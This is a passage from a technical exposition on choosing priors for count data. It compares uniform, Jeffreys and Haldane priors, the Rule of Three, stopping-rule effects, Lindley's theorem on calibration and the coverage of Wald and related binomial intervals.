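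When the event being counted has not yet occurred, the choice of prior can determine the conclusion. Suppose an established operation kills 5% of patients, and none of the first ten patients given a new operation has died. The uniform prior gives an estimated risk of 8.3% for the new operation, which favours the old one, while Jeffreys's prior gives 4.5%, which favours the new one.

Haldane's prior gives no answer here. After ten red balls the posterior would be proportional to $(1-\theta)^9/\theta$, and the area under this curve is infinite because it behaves like $1/\theta$ near zero. Cutting the prior off at a tiny fraction makes the area finite, but the answer depends on the cutoff. If $\theta$ must be at least one in a million, the 95% bound is 0.052, and if it must be at least one in a trillion, the bound is 0.020. Berger and colleagues warn against this kind of repair in general because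 the arbitrary cutoff controls the inference.

For the uniform prior, the posterior density after $n_0$ red balls is $(n_0+1)(1-\theta)^{n_0}$, and *The Bayesian Way* (2025) derives the bound $1-0.05^{1/(n_0+1)}$ from it. For large $n_0$ this is close to $3/n_0$, which medical statisticians call the Rule of Three. They usually justify it without a prior: if $\theta$ were larger, an unbroken run of red balls would occur less than 5% of the time. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, found that among the common non-informative priors only the uniform prior and one by Arnold Zellner agree with the rule. Zellner's prior, $\theta^\theta(1-\theta)^{1-\theta}$, is almost flat near zero, where the posterior is concentrated. Jeffreys's prior gives about $1.92/n_0$.

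The difference affects how long a trial has to run. To be 95% sure that a side effect occurs in fewer than one patient in a hundred, someone needs 298 patients without a case under a uniform prior, but only about 190 under Jeffreys's prior. A stopping rule in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses no prior and requires 299.

Tuyl and colleagues also correct a common misreading, that 3 is a safe upper limit for the number of events in a second trial of the same size. The number 3 limits the *expected* count, and the actual count varies around its expectation. If the uniform prior has led to the density $e^{-\lambda}$ for the expected count $\lambda$, the probability of $k$ events in the second trial is

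$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda}\,\frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}\,d\lambda=\frac{1}{2^{k+1}}.$$

The probability of at most three events is then 0.938, and the probability of at most four is 0.969, which is why they suggest a Rule of Four. With Jeffreys's prior, a limit of two events would be enough.

Tuyl and colleagues favour the uniform prior on this evidence. But agreement with the Rule of Three is a weak reason to choose it for anyone who wants the prior to follow from consistency, because the rule is derived from how often a procedure errs.

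### Event rates and known backgrounds

For the expected number $\lambda$ of events in a fixed time, the corresponding priors are $1$, $1/\sqrt\lambda$ and $1/\lambda$. Jeffreys's rule gives $1/\sqrt\lambda$ because the Fisher information of a Poisson count is $1/\lambda$. Jaynes derived $1/\lambda$ by considering two observers whose watches run at different rates. After $n$ events, the posterior means are $n+1$, $n+\tfrac12$ and $n$. If no events occur, the 95% upper bounds are 3.00 for the uniform prior and 1.92 for Jeffreys's, while $1/\lambda$ again gives a posterior that can't be normalized. In *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, Semkow (2023) found no acceptable classical treatment of a detector that records nothing, and used several uniform and reference priors instead.

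Most detectors also record background radiation. Let $b$ be its known expected count and $s$ the unknown expected count from the source. The total then has mean $s+b$, and Jeffreys's prior for $s$ becomes $1/\sqrt{s+b}$. *Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution* (2025) takes this dependence on $b$ as a sign that the prior does not really represent a degree of belief about the source.

The oddity is plain when a detector records no counts. The likelihood is then $e^{-(s+b)}$, which is proportional to $e^{-s}$ whatever the background $b$. With a uniform prior, the 95% upper bound on $s$ is therefore 3.00 for every $b$. With Jeffreys's prior, it is 1.92 if $b=0$ and 2.80 if $b=5$. A physicist using Jeffreys's prior who removed the detector's lead shielding would have to change her beliefs about the source before looking at the counter, and the difference would remain after she saw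 zero counts.

The uniform prior also causes practical problems when the range is unlimited. Comoglio, Fracchia and Rinaldi (2013), in *Bayesian Inference from Count Data Using Discrete Uniform Priors*, estimate the number of bacteria in a volume from the number in a sampled fraction $r$. They give every possible total the same prior probability because they see no reason to prefer any. Their software needs a finite range, and when all counts are zero its default range runs from 0 to $1/r$, where $r$ is the smallest fraction sampled. If a single sample of one hundredth of the volume contains no bacteria, the 95% upper bound on the total is 92 with this default and 298 with no upper limit on the range. Users can change the default, but when all counts are zero it largely determines the bound.

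### The same draws under two stopping rules

Suppose one person decides to draw ten balls, and only the last is white. Another decides to draw until a white ball appears, which happens on the tenth draw. They have seen the same sequence of colours, and both likelihoods are proportional to $\theta(1-\theta)^9$.

Jeffreys's rule nevertheless gives them different priors, because Fisher information is an average over data that could have occurred. For the second person the number of draws $m$ is random, with average $1/\theta$, and the information is

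$$I(\theta)=\frac{1}{\theta^2}+\frac{E[m]-1}{(1-\theta)^2}=\frac{1}{\theta^2(1-\theta)}.$$

The prior is now $\theta^{-1}(1-\theta)^{-1/2}$, which puts more weight on small fractions. The posterior mean is 0.095 for the person who waited for a white ball and 0.136 for the one who planned ten draws. Their 95% upper bounds are 0.270 and 0.331.

The order of experiments then matters too, as it did for the two voltage meters. In an example like those Kass and Wasserman use, one person carries out both procedures and gets one white ball in ten draws each time. The final posterior mean is 0.119 if the procedure with a fixed number of draws comes first and 0.098 if the wait for a white ball comes first, although the twenty colours are the same. Desideratum IIIa rules out this difference. Kass and Wasserman note that one could defend it by treating the choice of design as informative, since somebody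 who plans to wait for a white ball presumably expects to see one. However, Jeffreys's formula doesn't include what the planner knows about the urn.

Jeffreys's rule gives equivalent priors however the parameter is expressed, but those priors depend on the stopping rule. The uniform and Haldane priors do not depend on the stopping rule, though what the uniform rule implies does depend on which parameter it is applied to.

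### More colours than draws

Priors that differ little when estimating one fraction can differ greatly when estimating many. Berger and colleagues consider three draws from a thousand categories, which we can picture as colours of balls in an urn. Two of the balls drawn are one colour and the third is another. Jeffreys's prior adds half a ball of each colour to the counts, 500 balls in all, so the colour drawn twice has a posterior mean of $2.5/503$, or about 0.005. The posterior means of the two observed colours add up to about 0.008.

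Berger and colleagues recommend adding only a thousandth of a ball per colour, which raises the mean for the colour drawn twice to 0.50. *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model* (Tuyl, 2017) calls that prior inadequate when some counts are zero, and defends the uniform prior. The complaint has some support, because after the three draws the recommended prior gives a 95% probability that any particular unseen colour makes up less than $10^{-23}$ of the balls, and three draws are very little evidence for such confidence. But the uniform prior adds a whole ball per colour and gives the colour drawn twice a mean of only $3/1003$, so the fault that Berger and colleagues found in Jeffreys's prior is even worse in the uniform prior.

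### A hundred urns without a white ball

Many unknowns also cause the trouble in the example of Podobnik and Živko, where a person who has drawn only red balls from a hundred urns becomes almost certain that some urn holds white ones. With a separate uniform prior for the mean number of white balls in the draws from each urn, $\lambda_i$, the general formula for $N$ urns is

$$P(\text{some }\lambda_i>3)=1-\left(1-e^{-3}\right)^N.$$

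Any positive probability for a single urn grows toward certainty in this way as the number of urns increases, so changing each urn's prior hardly helps as long as the urns remain unrelated.

The posterior makes it almost certain that at least one urn has a mean above 3, but the draws are strong evidence against this. If one did, the probability of drawing no white ball from any urn would be less than 5%.

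The certainty comes from the prior. If the urns' means are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 100, the probability before any draw that all hundred are below 3 is $0.03^{100}$, so the person was already sure that some urns hold plenty of white balls. The red draws make a high mean less likely in each urn, but not by enough to make it likely that all hundred means are low. Kass and Wasserman discuss this danger under the heading of priors that dominate the data, and report Bradley Efron's warning that it is especially serious for the largest of many parameters.

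One Bayesian reply is to connect the urns through a shared prior that still allows their means to differ. For example, the means could follow an exponential distribution with an unknown average, with a uniform prior on the resulting chance that an urn yields no white ball. A hundred red results then show that the average is small, and the probability that some mean exceeds 3 drops below one in a billion. This relies on the additional knowledge, or the guess, that the urns have something in common.

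If the urns differ only in their names, desideratum IIIc requires that exchanging the names leave the joint prior unchanged. Unrelated uniform priors and a shared prior both meet this condition, so treating the urns as unrelated is also an assumption.

Another reply is to give a positive probability to an urn with no white balls. Any continuous density for $\theta$ gives $\theta=0$ a probability of zero, which no number of red draws can raise, so anyone who uses one assumes from the outset that every urn contains white balls. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2024), in *On the Certainty of an Inductive Inference*, credit Jeffreys with seeing more than a century ago that a "point mass" at zero might be needed, and propose a way to include one.

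Suppose the prior puts probability 1/2 on an all-red urn and spreads the rest uniformly. After ten red balls, the probability that the urn is all red is 11/12, and the 95% upper bound on the white fraction is 0.045, compared with 0.238 under the uniform prior alone. After a hundred red balls from each of a hundred unrelated urns, the probability that some urn is more than 3% white is 0.044, compared with 0.991 without the point mass. With ten thousand such urns, it rises to 0.989. So if the urns are unrelated, the point mass only increases the number of urns needed before this probability gets close to 1.

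Combining the two replies removes it. Let an unknown share $w$ of urns be all red, with a uniform prior for $w$, and let the other urns have uniform white fractions. After a hundred red draws from each of $N$ urns, the probability that none contains a white ball is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 w^N\,dw}{\int_0^1\left[w+\frac{1-w}{101}\right]^N dw}\approx\frac{100}{101},$$

and it stays at this value however many urns there are. The price is a belief that all-red urns are a real possibility. A person who had watched somebody fill the urns with evenly spread fractions would know better, and should accept the near-certainty of white balls that Podobnik and Živko find unacceptable.

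Engineers face the same question when they monitor many components that have never failed. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) addresses it without priors, by seeking an upper bound on the largest probability among the outcomes that have not yet occurred.

### Current recommendations

Recent advice differs by field. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes the uniform-prior estimate, $(n+1)/(n_0+2)$ after $n$ failures in $n_0$ demands, as a common approach in safety work, and regards its starting value of 1/2 as generally conservative. But that caution compounds quickly across components. If each of a hundred components has passed all ten of its tests, the estimate gives each a 1/12 probability of failing at the next demand. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least one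 component fails is then 0.9998. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious bounds and non-informative priors can backfire in this way when used in a further prediction or decision.

The choice of prior hardly matters when counts are larger. *Bayesian sequential analysis of adverse events with binary data* (2025) reports similar results from the uniform and Jeffreys priors in three applications. One of them ends with a count of 44 in 100, for which both priors give a posterior mean of 0.44.

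*Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) rejects both priors for comparing treatments, because doctors know far more beforehand than these priors express. It wrongly describes the difference between two success rates with independent Jeffreys priors as U-shaped, with most of the probability near $\pm1$. The density is highest at zero, and differences of more than 90 percentage points have a total probability of only 0.07. The objection still holds, because few treatments have effects anywhere near 50 points, yet Jeffreys priors give a probability of 0.37 to a difference larger than that, and uniform priors give 0.25.

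The paper recommends informative priors and cites a 1965 proposal by Novick and Grizzle to express them as results from earlier patients. If $z$ of $m$ comparable patients had the outcome, the prior is proportional to $\theta^z(1-\theta)^{m-z}$. With one case among fifty earlier patients and none among ten new ones, the estimated risk is 3.2%. This is sensible advice wherever comparable patients exist, but it still requires a prior for the first of them. The formula assumes that this prior was uniform. With Jeffreys's prior instead, the estimate would be 2.5%.

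## When stated probabilities match long-run frequencies

The desiderata do not imply any of the usual priors for counts, but one can still test the probabilities those priors lead to. Podobnik and Živko added a desideratum IV to Jaynes's list, which requires a theory of plausible inference to specify operations that could refute any probability it assigns. They took the idea from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a statement about the world has to be falsifiable.

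A single case can't refute a probability of 0.19, so testing whether stated probabilities match long-run frequencies takes many cases. Suppose a random number generator produces a series of numbers from distributions of a known form. Whoever runs the generator may choose the parameter value for each number in any way. For each number separately, a person states an interval that contains the parameter with probability $\delta$, say 95%. The true values are then revealed. The person's probabilities are calibrated if the coverage, the long-run fraction of intervals that contain the true value, equals $\delta$. Since the parameter values could have been chosen in any way, the coverage has to be $\delta$ for every possible value.

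### A condition for exact coverage

Let $F(x,\theta)$ again be the probability that the datum is at most $x$, and suppose that for each $x$ it falls steadily from 1 to 0 as $\theta$ increases. Suppose also that a person's posterior satisfies

$$P(\theta<\theta_0\mid x)=1-F(x,\theta_0).$$

The person reports the upper limit below which this posterior puts probability $\delta$. The limit lies above the true value $\theta$ exactly when $1-F(x,\theta)<\delta$, which means that $x$ is among the highest fraction $\delta$ of the data that $\theta$ can produce. This happens with probability $\delta$, whatever $\theta$ is. Intervals between two such limits have exact coverage too. Differentiating gives the condition

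$$f(\theta\mid x)=\left|\frac{\partial F(x,\theta)}{\partial\theta}\right|,$$

which also applies if $F$ increases with $\theta$.

For a location parameter, $F$ depends only on $x-\mu$, so the size of its derivative with respect to $\mu$ is the density $\phi(x-\mu)$, which is the likelihood times 1. For a scale parameter, $F$ depends only on $t/\tau$, and the size of its derivative with respect to $\tau$ is $(t/\tau)\,f(t\mid\tau)$, which is the likelihood times $1/\tau$, up to a constant. Podobnik and Živko derived these same factors from invariance.

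Calibration also singles out $r=1$ among the factors $\tau^{-r}$, all of which are consistent with the comparison of clocks. With $r=1$, the 95% upper limit after one decay is 19.5 times the decay time and exceeds the true lifetime in 95% of cases. With $r=2$, the limit is only 2.8 times the decay time and exceeds the true lifetime in 70% of cases. With $r=\tfrac12$, the limit exceeds the true lifetime in 99.8% of cases. Someone who rejects the argument from an unknown width can therefore reach $r=1$ by requiring exact coverage.

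*Fiducial inference then and now* (Dawid, 2020) traces the formula to the statistician R. A. Fisher, who introduced it in 1930, long before this theory, and called the result a fiducial distribution. Before the experiment, $F(x,\theta)$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever $\theta$ is. Fisher assumed that this remains true once $x$ is known and only $\theta$ is uncertain. The rules of probability do not justify that step, since they give no distribution for $\theta$ without a prior. Podobnik and Živko don't need this assumption, because they obtain the posterior from the other desiderata and use the formula only as a check.

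Podobnik and Živko wrote in 2005 that an inference is calibrated if and only if it meets this condition, but in their 2008 paper they called the condition only sufficient. The Weibull shape parameter shows that the weaker claim is right. Its derivative of $F$ never integrates to one, so the condition fails. For a datum above 1, the factor $1/\theta$ still gives a posterior, $P(\theta>\theta_0\mid x)=e^{1-x^{\theta_0}}$. Among data above 1, $x^\theta-1$ has an exponential distribution with mean 1, so this probability, evaluated at the true shape, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The same holds for data below 1. The intervals therefore have exact coverage, although Podobnik and Živko had offered this family as a counterexample.

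### Lindley's theorem

In 1958 the statistician Dennis Lindley asked when a Bayesian posterior can meet Fisher's condition. Suppose that $F$ decreases with $\theta$ and that the posterior is $\pi(\theta)f(x\mid\theta)/\eta(x)$. Since $f$ is the derivative of $F$ with respect to $x$, the condition becomes

$$\frac{1}{\eta(x)}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}+\frac{1}{\pi(\theta)}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial\theta}=0.$$

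A continuous group leads to an equation of the same form, with the speeds $u(x)$ and $v(\theta)$ in place of $1/\eta$ and $1/\pi$, and the solution is also the same. With the new labels $z=\int\eta\,dx$ and $\mu=\int\pi\,d\theta$, $F$ depends only on $z-\mu$, so $\mu$ is a location parameter. A Bayesian posterior can therefore meet the condition only if some relabelling turns the problem into a location problem.

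Taraldsen and Lindqvist (2015) reproduce the proof in *Fiducial and Posterior Sampling* and point out that the matching prior is always improper, because it is uniform in $\mu$ over the whole line. So a proper prior can't meet the condition, even for continuous data. For example, if the lifetime is known to lie between 3 and 8 picoseconds and the factor $1/\tau$ is cut off at those limits, the posterior's lower quartile is at least 3.55 picoseconds, however short the decay time. The central 50% interval therefore never contains a true lifetime of 3.2 picoseconds.

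Podobnik and Živko used the Consistency Theorem where Lindley had used Bayes' theorem, and got the same result. They concluded that consistency and calibration lead to the same inferences, although they look like almost opposite starting points. Any inference known to be consistent is calibrated, they wrote, and any calibrated inference is consistent if it can be written as a factor times the likelihood.

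That last condition is essential. For the gamma distribution with unknown shape $\kappa$ and known scale, $F$ falls steadily from 1 to 0 as $\kappa$ increases, so Fisher's formula gives a calibrated distribution. If a process takes one unit of time, the probability that $\kappa$ is below 1 is $e^{-1}$, or 0.37. Taraldsen and Lindqvist conjectured that no prior produces this distribution. For a single observation, the conjecture follows from Lindley's theorem, because every location family is invariant under shifts and this family has no symmetry.

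The calibrated distribution for $\kappa$ also gives different results when two data are used in different orders. Suppose that one process takes 0.1 units of time and another takes 3. A person can apply Fisher's formula to either time and then update on the other by Bayes' theorem. The odds of $\kappa=2$ against $\kappa=1$ are 18% higher if they start with the longer time, which violates desideratum IIIa. *The fiducial-Bayes fusion* (2023) instead treats such conflicts, which Lindley studied, as counterexamples to the use of Bayes' theorem, on the ground that nobody had a reason to doubt Fisher's formula. Followers of Cox do have a reason, because they have already accepted requirements that imply Bayes' theorem.

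Lindley's theorem also explains the marginalization paradox. Alice's posterior for the ratio $\mu/\sigma$, computed with the factor $1/\sigma$, is calibrated and depends on the readings only through $z$. As Dawid explains, the distribution of $z$ is not a location family in any labelling, so Bob cannot reproduce her answer with any prior for the ratio.

### Two priors for one count

For counts, the condition splits in two because "at most $n$" and "fewer than $n$" are different events. For a Poisson count with mean $\mu$, nearly all the terms cancel when we differentiate:

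$$-\frac{\partial}{\partial\mu}P(N\le n\mid\mu)=\frac{\mu^{n}e^{-\mu}}{n!},\qquad -\frac{\partial}{\partial\mu}P(N<n\mid\mu)=\frac{\mu^{n-1}e^{-\mu}}{(n-1)!}.$$

The first expression is the posterior from a uniform prior, and the second is the posterior from the prior $1/\mu$.

Each prior gives one trustworthy limit. An upper limit is too low when the count is unusually small, so it depends on the probability of a count of at most $n$. A lower limit is too high when the count is unusually large, so it depends on the probability of a count of $n$ or more, which is one minus the probability of fewer than $n$. Garwood's intervals, which *Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution* recommends to physicists, therefore combine the upper limit from one prior with the lower limit from the other. The table shows the limits after three events.

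| Method | 95% lower limit | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 1.37 | 7.75 |
| Prior $1/\mu$ | 0.82 | 6.30 |
| Jeffreys's prior $1/\sqrt\mu$ | 1.08 | 7.03 |
| Garwood | 0.82 | 7.75 |

Physicists have noticed both parts of this result. *Neutrino emission upper limits with maximum likelihood estimators* (2020) notes that a uniform prior gives the same upper limits as the frequentist method, and that this is not trivial because a Poisson mean is not a location parameter. *Joint Bayesian Treatment of Poisson and Gaussian Experiments in a Chi-squared Statistic* reports that with the prior $1/\mu$ the lower limits agree but the upper ones do not. These findings are consistent with Lindley's theorem, since neither prior matches both frequentist limits.

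With the wrong prior, a 95% limit can fail in far more than 5% of cases. If the true mean is 0.3, a uniform prior gives a lower limit of 0.36 or more whenever at least one event is seen, so the limit is too high in 26% of cases. If the true mean is 3.1, the prior $1/\mu$ gives an upper limit of 3.00 after one event, which is too low, and no proper posterior after zero events. Together these outcomes occur in 18% of cases.

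For $n$ white balls in $n_0$ draws, the same calculation gives the prior $1/(1-\theta)$ for the upper limit and $1/\theta$ for the lower. Together these priors produce the Clopper–Pearson interval, the usual frequentist interval for a proportion. After one white ball in ten draws, its 95% upper limit is 0.394, compared with 0.364 from a uniform prior. If the true fraction is 0.37, the uniform prior's limit is too low in 6.8% of cases instead of 5%. The prior $1/(1-\theta)$ acts like a uniform prior with one fewer red ball, which is why a uniform prior required 298 patients without a side effect and a stopping rule without a prior required 299.

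Veronese and Melilli (2016), in *Fiducial, confidence and objective Bayesian posterior distributions for a multidimensional parameter*, suggest combining the two distributions by taking their geometric mean. This amounts to using the prior $\sqrt{1\cdot 1/\mu}$ for the Poisson mean and $1/\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}$ for the white fraction. Both are Jeffreys's priors, so his rule can be seen as a compromise between the two limits, although neither of the limits it produces has guaranteed coverage.

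Coverage, like Fisher information, is an average over data that could have occurred, so it also depends on the stopping rule. If the only white ball comes on the tenth draw, the exact 95% upper limit is 0.283 for someone who planned to stop at the first white ball and 0.394 for someone who planned ten draws. Someone combining both experiments then has the same problem with the order of the data as a user of Jeffreys's rule.

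### One ball from each urn

Podobnik and Živko illustrate the failure of calibration with a single draw from each of many urns. Under a uniform prior on the fraction of white balls, the shortest intervals with 50% probability are $(0.707,\,1)$ after a white ball and $(0,\,0.293)$ after a red one. If every urn is half white, neither interval contains the true fraction, so statements assigned 50% probability are always wrong.

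The coverage is zero for every fraction between 0.293 and 0.707. Below that range, only a red ball leads to an interval that contains $\theta$, so the coverage is $1-\theta$. Above it, the coverage is $\theta$. With central intervals, $(0.5,\,0.866)$ after white and $(0.134,\,0.5)$ after red, the coverage is still zero for some fractions, but these are now below 0.134 or above 0.866.

A different prior would not give exact coverage either. With one draw there are only two intervals, one for each colour. For a given $\theta$, the coverage is 0 if neither interval contains $\theta$, $\theta$ if only the interval for white does, $1-\theta$ if only the interval for red does, and 1 if both do. None of these values is one half unless $\theta=\tfrac12$. For the same reason, frequentist intervals can't have exact coverage. The Clopper–Pearson intervals at the 50% level are $(0.25,\,1)$ and $(0,\,0.75)$,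 and they contain the true fraction at least 75% of the time, and always if it is between 0.25 and 0.75. The lack of exact coverage is therefore due to the experiment and isn't evidence against the uniform prior in particular.

A Bayesian can reply that exact coverage for every $\theta$ is more than a probability promises. Over the joint distribution of parameter and data, the average coverage is the average of the posterior probabilities, and each of those is $\delta$. For the urns and the shortest intervals,

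$$\int_0^{0.293}(1-\theta)\,d\theta+\int_{0.707}^{1}\theta\,d\theta=\frac12.$$

The match holds for any proper prior and any rule for choosing intervals, with counts as well as continuous data. Podobnik and Živko accept it when somebody knows that the white fractions are evenly spread, and they call such inferences calibrated. Strictly, this standard differs from the one they apply to an ignorant person, because the same intervals still have zero coverage among the urns that are half white.

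They object that an ignorant person has no grounds for expecting the fractions to be evenly spread. If their true density is $6\theta(1-\theta)$, for example, the average coverage of the 50% intervals drops to 34%. This is a good reason not to present the 50% as a prediction about actual urns, but it does not show that the uniform prior violates desideratum IV. The desideratum requires only that a test could refute the stated probability, and a collection of half-white urns would refute it. Ruling out the uniform prior requires a stronger condition, that the probabilities pass the test however the urns were filled. No inference from one ball can meet that condition without an additional source of randomness.

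*Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution* avoids the dispute by separating the task of describing the measurement from that of expressing a belief about the true value. An interval with known coverage does the first, and the paper describes the search for one interval that does both as futile. For counts, the difference between the two priors supports this view. The exception is Podobnik and Živko's location parameters, for which one interval serves both purposes.

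### Adding a random number

Randomized intervals do achieve exact coverage for counts. After observing $n$, the person draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and replaces $F$ by

$$P(N<n\mid\theta)+u\,P(N=n\mid\theta).$$

For any fixed $\theta$, this quantity is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, as $F$ is for continuous data, so the argument for exact limits works as before.

With one draw from the urn, the 50% upper limit after a red ball is $1-1/(2u)$, or zero if $u$ is below one half. After a white ball it is $1/[2(1-u)]$, or 1 if $u$ is above one half. Suppose the fraction of white balls is $\theta=0.25$. A white ball always gives a limit above $\theta$, and a red ball does so if $u$ is above 2/3, which has probability 1/3. The coverage is therefore $0.25+0.75\cdot\tfrac13=0.5$, and it is the same for every other value of $\theta$.

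However, the conclusion depends on a number unrelated to the urn. If two people have each seen a red ball, the one who draws $u=0.8$ reports an upper limit of 0.375, and the one who draws $u=0.3$ reports a limit of zero. *Bayesian Multiresolution Modeling Of Georeferenced Data* (2020) mentions the drawback that different statisticians may report different results from the same data. If the limits stand for degrees of plausibility, this also violates desideratum IIIc, because the two people know the same things about the urn.

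In 2005, Charles Geyer and Glen Meeden proposed a remedy, which the software package described in *FRCI* (2026) implements for normal, binomial and Poisson data. For each parameter value, the person reports the probability that a randomized interval would have contained it, instead of drawing $u$. After a red ball, the fraction 0.25 gets the value 1/3 in this "fuzzy" interval, and every fraction above one half gets zero. Everyone with the same data now reports the same values, and the average of the reported values is exactly one half for every $\theta$. But these values are not probabilities for $\theta$, so the product and sum rules do not apply to them.

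Exact coverage is also too easy to achieve to be a sufficient test. Someone could ignore the ball, toss a coin, and report the whole range from 0 to 1 after heads and an empty interval after tails. These "50% intervals" contain the true fraction exactly half the time, even though the person knows after each toss whether the interval contains it.

### More than one parameter

Podobnik and Živko claim that consistency and calibration are equivalent only "in the scalar cases", those with a single unknown parameter. When a position and a width are both unknown, the factor $1/\sigma$ still gives exact coverage for each. But the equivalence fails for some questions involving several parameters, including the Fisher–Behrens comparison of two instruments of unknown accuracy.

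Suppose that each instrument gives two readings, and let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be half the distance between the readings of the first and second instruments, respectively. The theory then gives a probability of exactly one half that the difference between the two true positions lies within $s_1+s_2$ of the difference between the averages. Such intervals contain the true difference about half the time if one instrument is far more accurate than the other, but two thirds of the time if the instruments are equally accurate and the noise is normal. Every step leading to this interval follows Podobnik and Živko's rules, so an inference they regard as consistent is not calibrated here.

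This discrepancy is on the cautious side, unlike the one in an example that Veronese and Melilli trace back to Charles Stein in 1959. Suppose someone measures fifty unrelated quantities once each, with normal noise of standard deviation 1, and wants to know the sum of their squares. With a constant factor for each quantity, every separate inference is consistent and calibrated, and the product rule combines them into a joint distribution.

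The noise adds about 1 to each squared reading on average, so the squared readings add up to about 50 more than the true sum. The joint distribution adds another 50 instead of correcting for this, because it spreads each quantity around its reading just as the noise spread the reading around the quantity. If the squared readings add up to 100, the joint distribution gives a 95% interval for the true sum of 109 to 196. Dawid compares this with the interval of 21 to 89 that comes from the distribution of the summed squares alone. If the true sum is 50, intervals from the joint distribution almost never contain it.

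Podobnik and Živko could start from the sum of squares alone and accept the second interval, but they objected when Bob did the same with the ratio $\mu/\sigma$. Using all the readings gave exact coverage for the ratio but gives almost none for the sum of squares, so they have to choose between the rule that all the evidence counts and the requirement that probabilities match frequencies.

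## Collecting more data, or recording times instead of counts

Podobnik and Živko advise people to keep drawing until they have seen many white and many red balls, because the distribution of the count then comes close to a continuous distribution that their theory covers. They do not recommend any of the usual priors for counts.

### The Gaussian limit

Let $x=n/n_0$ be the observed fraction of white balls. When $n$ and $n_0-n$ are both much larger than 1, $x$ has a nearly Gaussian distribution with mean $\theta$ and standard deviation

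$$\sigma(\theta)=\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n_0}}.$$

Here $\theta$ affects both the position and the width of the curve. But after many draws $x$ is close to $\theta$, so Podobnik and Živko replace $\sigma(\theta)$ by $\sigma(x)$ and treat the width as known. Then $\theta$ only shifts the curve, so it is a location parameter with a constant factor. The posterior is a Gaussian centred at $x$ with standard deviation $\sigma(x)$. They add that the possible values of $x$ now lie so close together that the states of knowledge are practically continuous, which also closes the gap in the proof of Cox's theorem.

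They offer the same remedy for continuous families that cannot be reduced to a location parameter, such as the Weibull distribution with unknown shape. With enough measurements, the parameter value with the highest likelihood follows a nearly Gaussian distribution around the true value. They call their theory "effective", a word physicists use for theories that hold only near some limit.

The central 95% of the posterior for the urn is

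$$x\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{x(1-x)}{n_0}}.$$

Statisticians call this the Wald interval and derive it without a prior or factor. After 10 white balls in 100 draws, it runs from 0.041 to 0.159. *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* (Kahouadji, 2025) reports that the overwhelming majority of introductory and intermediate textbooks still teach it as the standard interval, despite its poor coverage.

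The Gaussian limit does not single out a constant factor for $\theta$. Harney's angle $\varphi$, with $\theta=\sin^2\varphi$, is closer to being a location parameter, because the standard deviation of its estimate is about $1/(2\sqrt{n_0})$ whatever the urn contains. A constant factor for $\varphi$ is Jeffreys's prior for $\theta$. Both choices, like any other smooth positive factor, lead to the same Gaussian, because the likelihood becomes so narrow that the factor hardly varies across it. When Podobnik and Živko compare rival factors for a position and a width, they themselves warn that convergence "certainly does not guarantee either of the two to be correct".

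The agreement is still useful in practice, and it comes quickly. After 10 white balls in 100 draws, the posterior means are 0.108 for the uniform prior, 0.104 for Jeffreys's and 0.100 for Haldane's, while the posterior standard deviation is about 0.03. With 1,000 white balls in 10,000 draws, the largest difference between the means is 0.00008 and the standard deviation is 0.003. The differences between the means therefore shrink faster than the standard deviation does.

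### How often the Wald interval contains the true fraction

The coverage of the Wald interval converges much less smoothly. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (2001), Brown, Cai and DasGupta calculated it exactly for many combinations of white fraction and number of draws. The table gives some of their results for the 95% interval.

| White fraction | Draws | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
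| 0.5 | 17 | 0.951 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 0.904 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.919 |
| 0.2 | 30 | 0.946 |
| 0.2 | 98 | 0.928 |
| 0.005 | 591 | 0.945 |
| 0.005 | 592 | 0.792 |
| 0.005 | 953 | 0.948 |
| 0.005 | 954 | 0.852 |

One additional draw can make the interval much less reliable. With 17 draws from a half-white urn, every count from 5 to 12 gives an interval containing 0.5. With 18 draws, only the counts from 6 to 12 do. The coverage jumps because this set can only gain or lose whole counts. It can also jump when the fraction changes slightly. With 100 draws, the coverage is 0.952 for a fraction of 0.106 and 0.911 for 0.107.

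The sudden drop at 592 draws has the same cause. After a single white ball, the upper end of the interval is about $2.96/n_0$, which is just above 0.005 for 591 draws and just below it for 592. About 15% of such experiments yield a single white ball, and at 592 draws the interval misses 0.005 in all of them.

Much of the trouble with small fractions comes from replacing $\sigma(\theta)$ with $\sigma(x)$. If every ball drawn is red, $\sigma(x)$ is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. The Wilson interval (1927) keeps $\sigma(\theta)$ and includes every $\theta$ within $1.96\,\sigma(\theta)$ of $x$. For 592 draws and a white fraction of 0.005, its coverage is 0.97. But with this interval, $\theta$ affects the width again and is not a location parameter, so Podobnik and Živko's argument for a constant factor no longer applies.

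For up to 40 draws, Brown and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or the central interval from Jeffreys's prior. For more draws they prefer a method by Alan Agresti and Brent Coull, which at the 95% level adds two balls of each colour to the data and uses the Wald formula. So a prior that the desiderata do not support can give better coverage than the remedy meant to restore consistency. Coverage still oscillates somewhat with any method that does not use random numbers.

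### Rare events

If white balls are rare, their count approximately follows a Poisson distribution, whose shape depends only on the expected count $n_0\theta$. A large number of draws is therefore not enough by itself to bring the distribution close to a Gaussian. If the white fraction is a tenth as large, it takes ten times as many draws to get equally close.

Textbooks often allow the Wald interval when the expected numbers of both colours are at least 5, or at least 10. Brown and colleagues proved that even the stricter condition does not guarantee good coverage. However many draws there are, the interval's coverage is about 0.926 or less for some urns that meet the condition.

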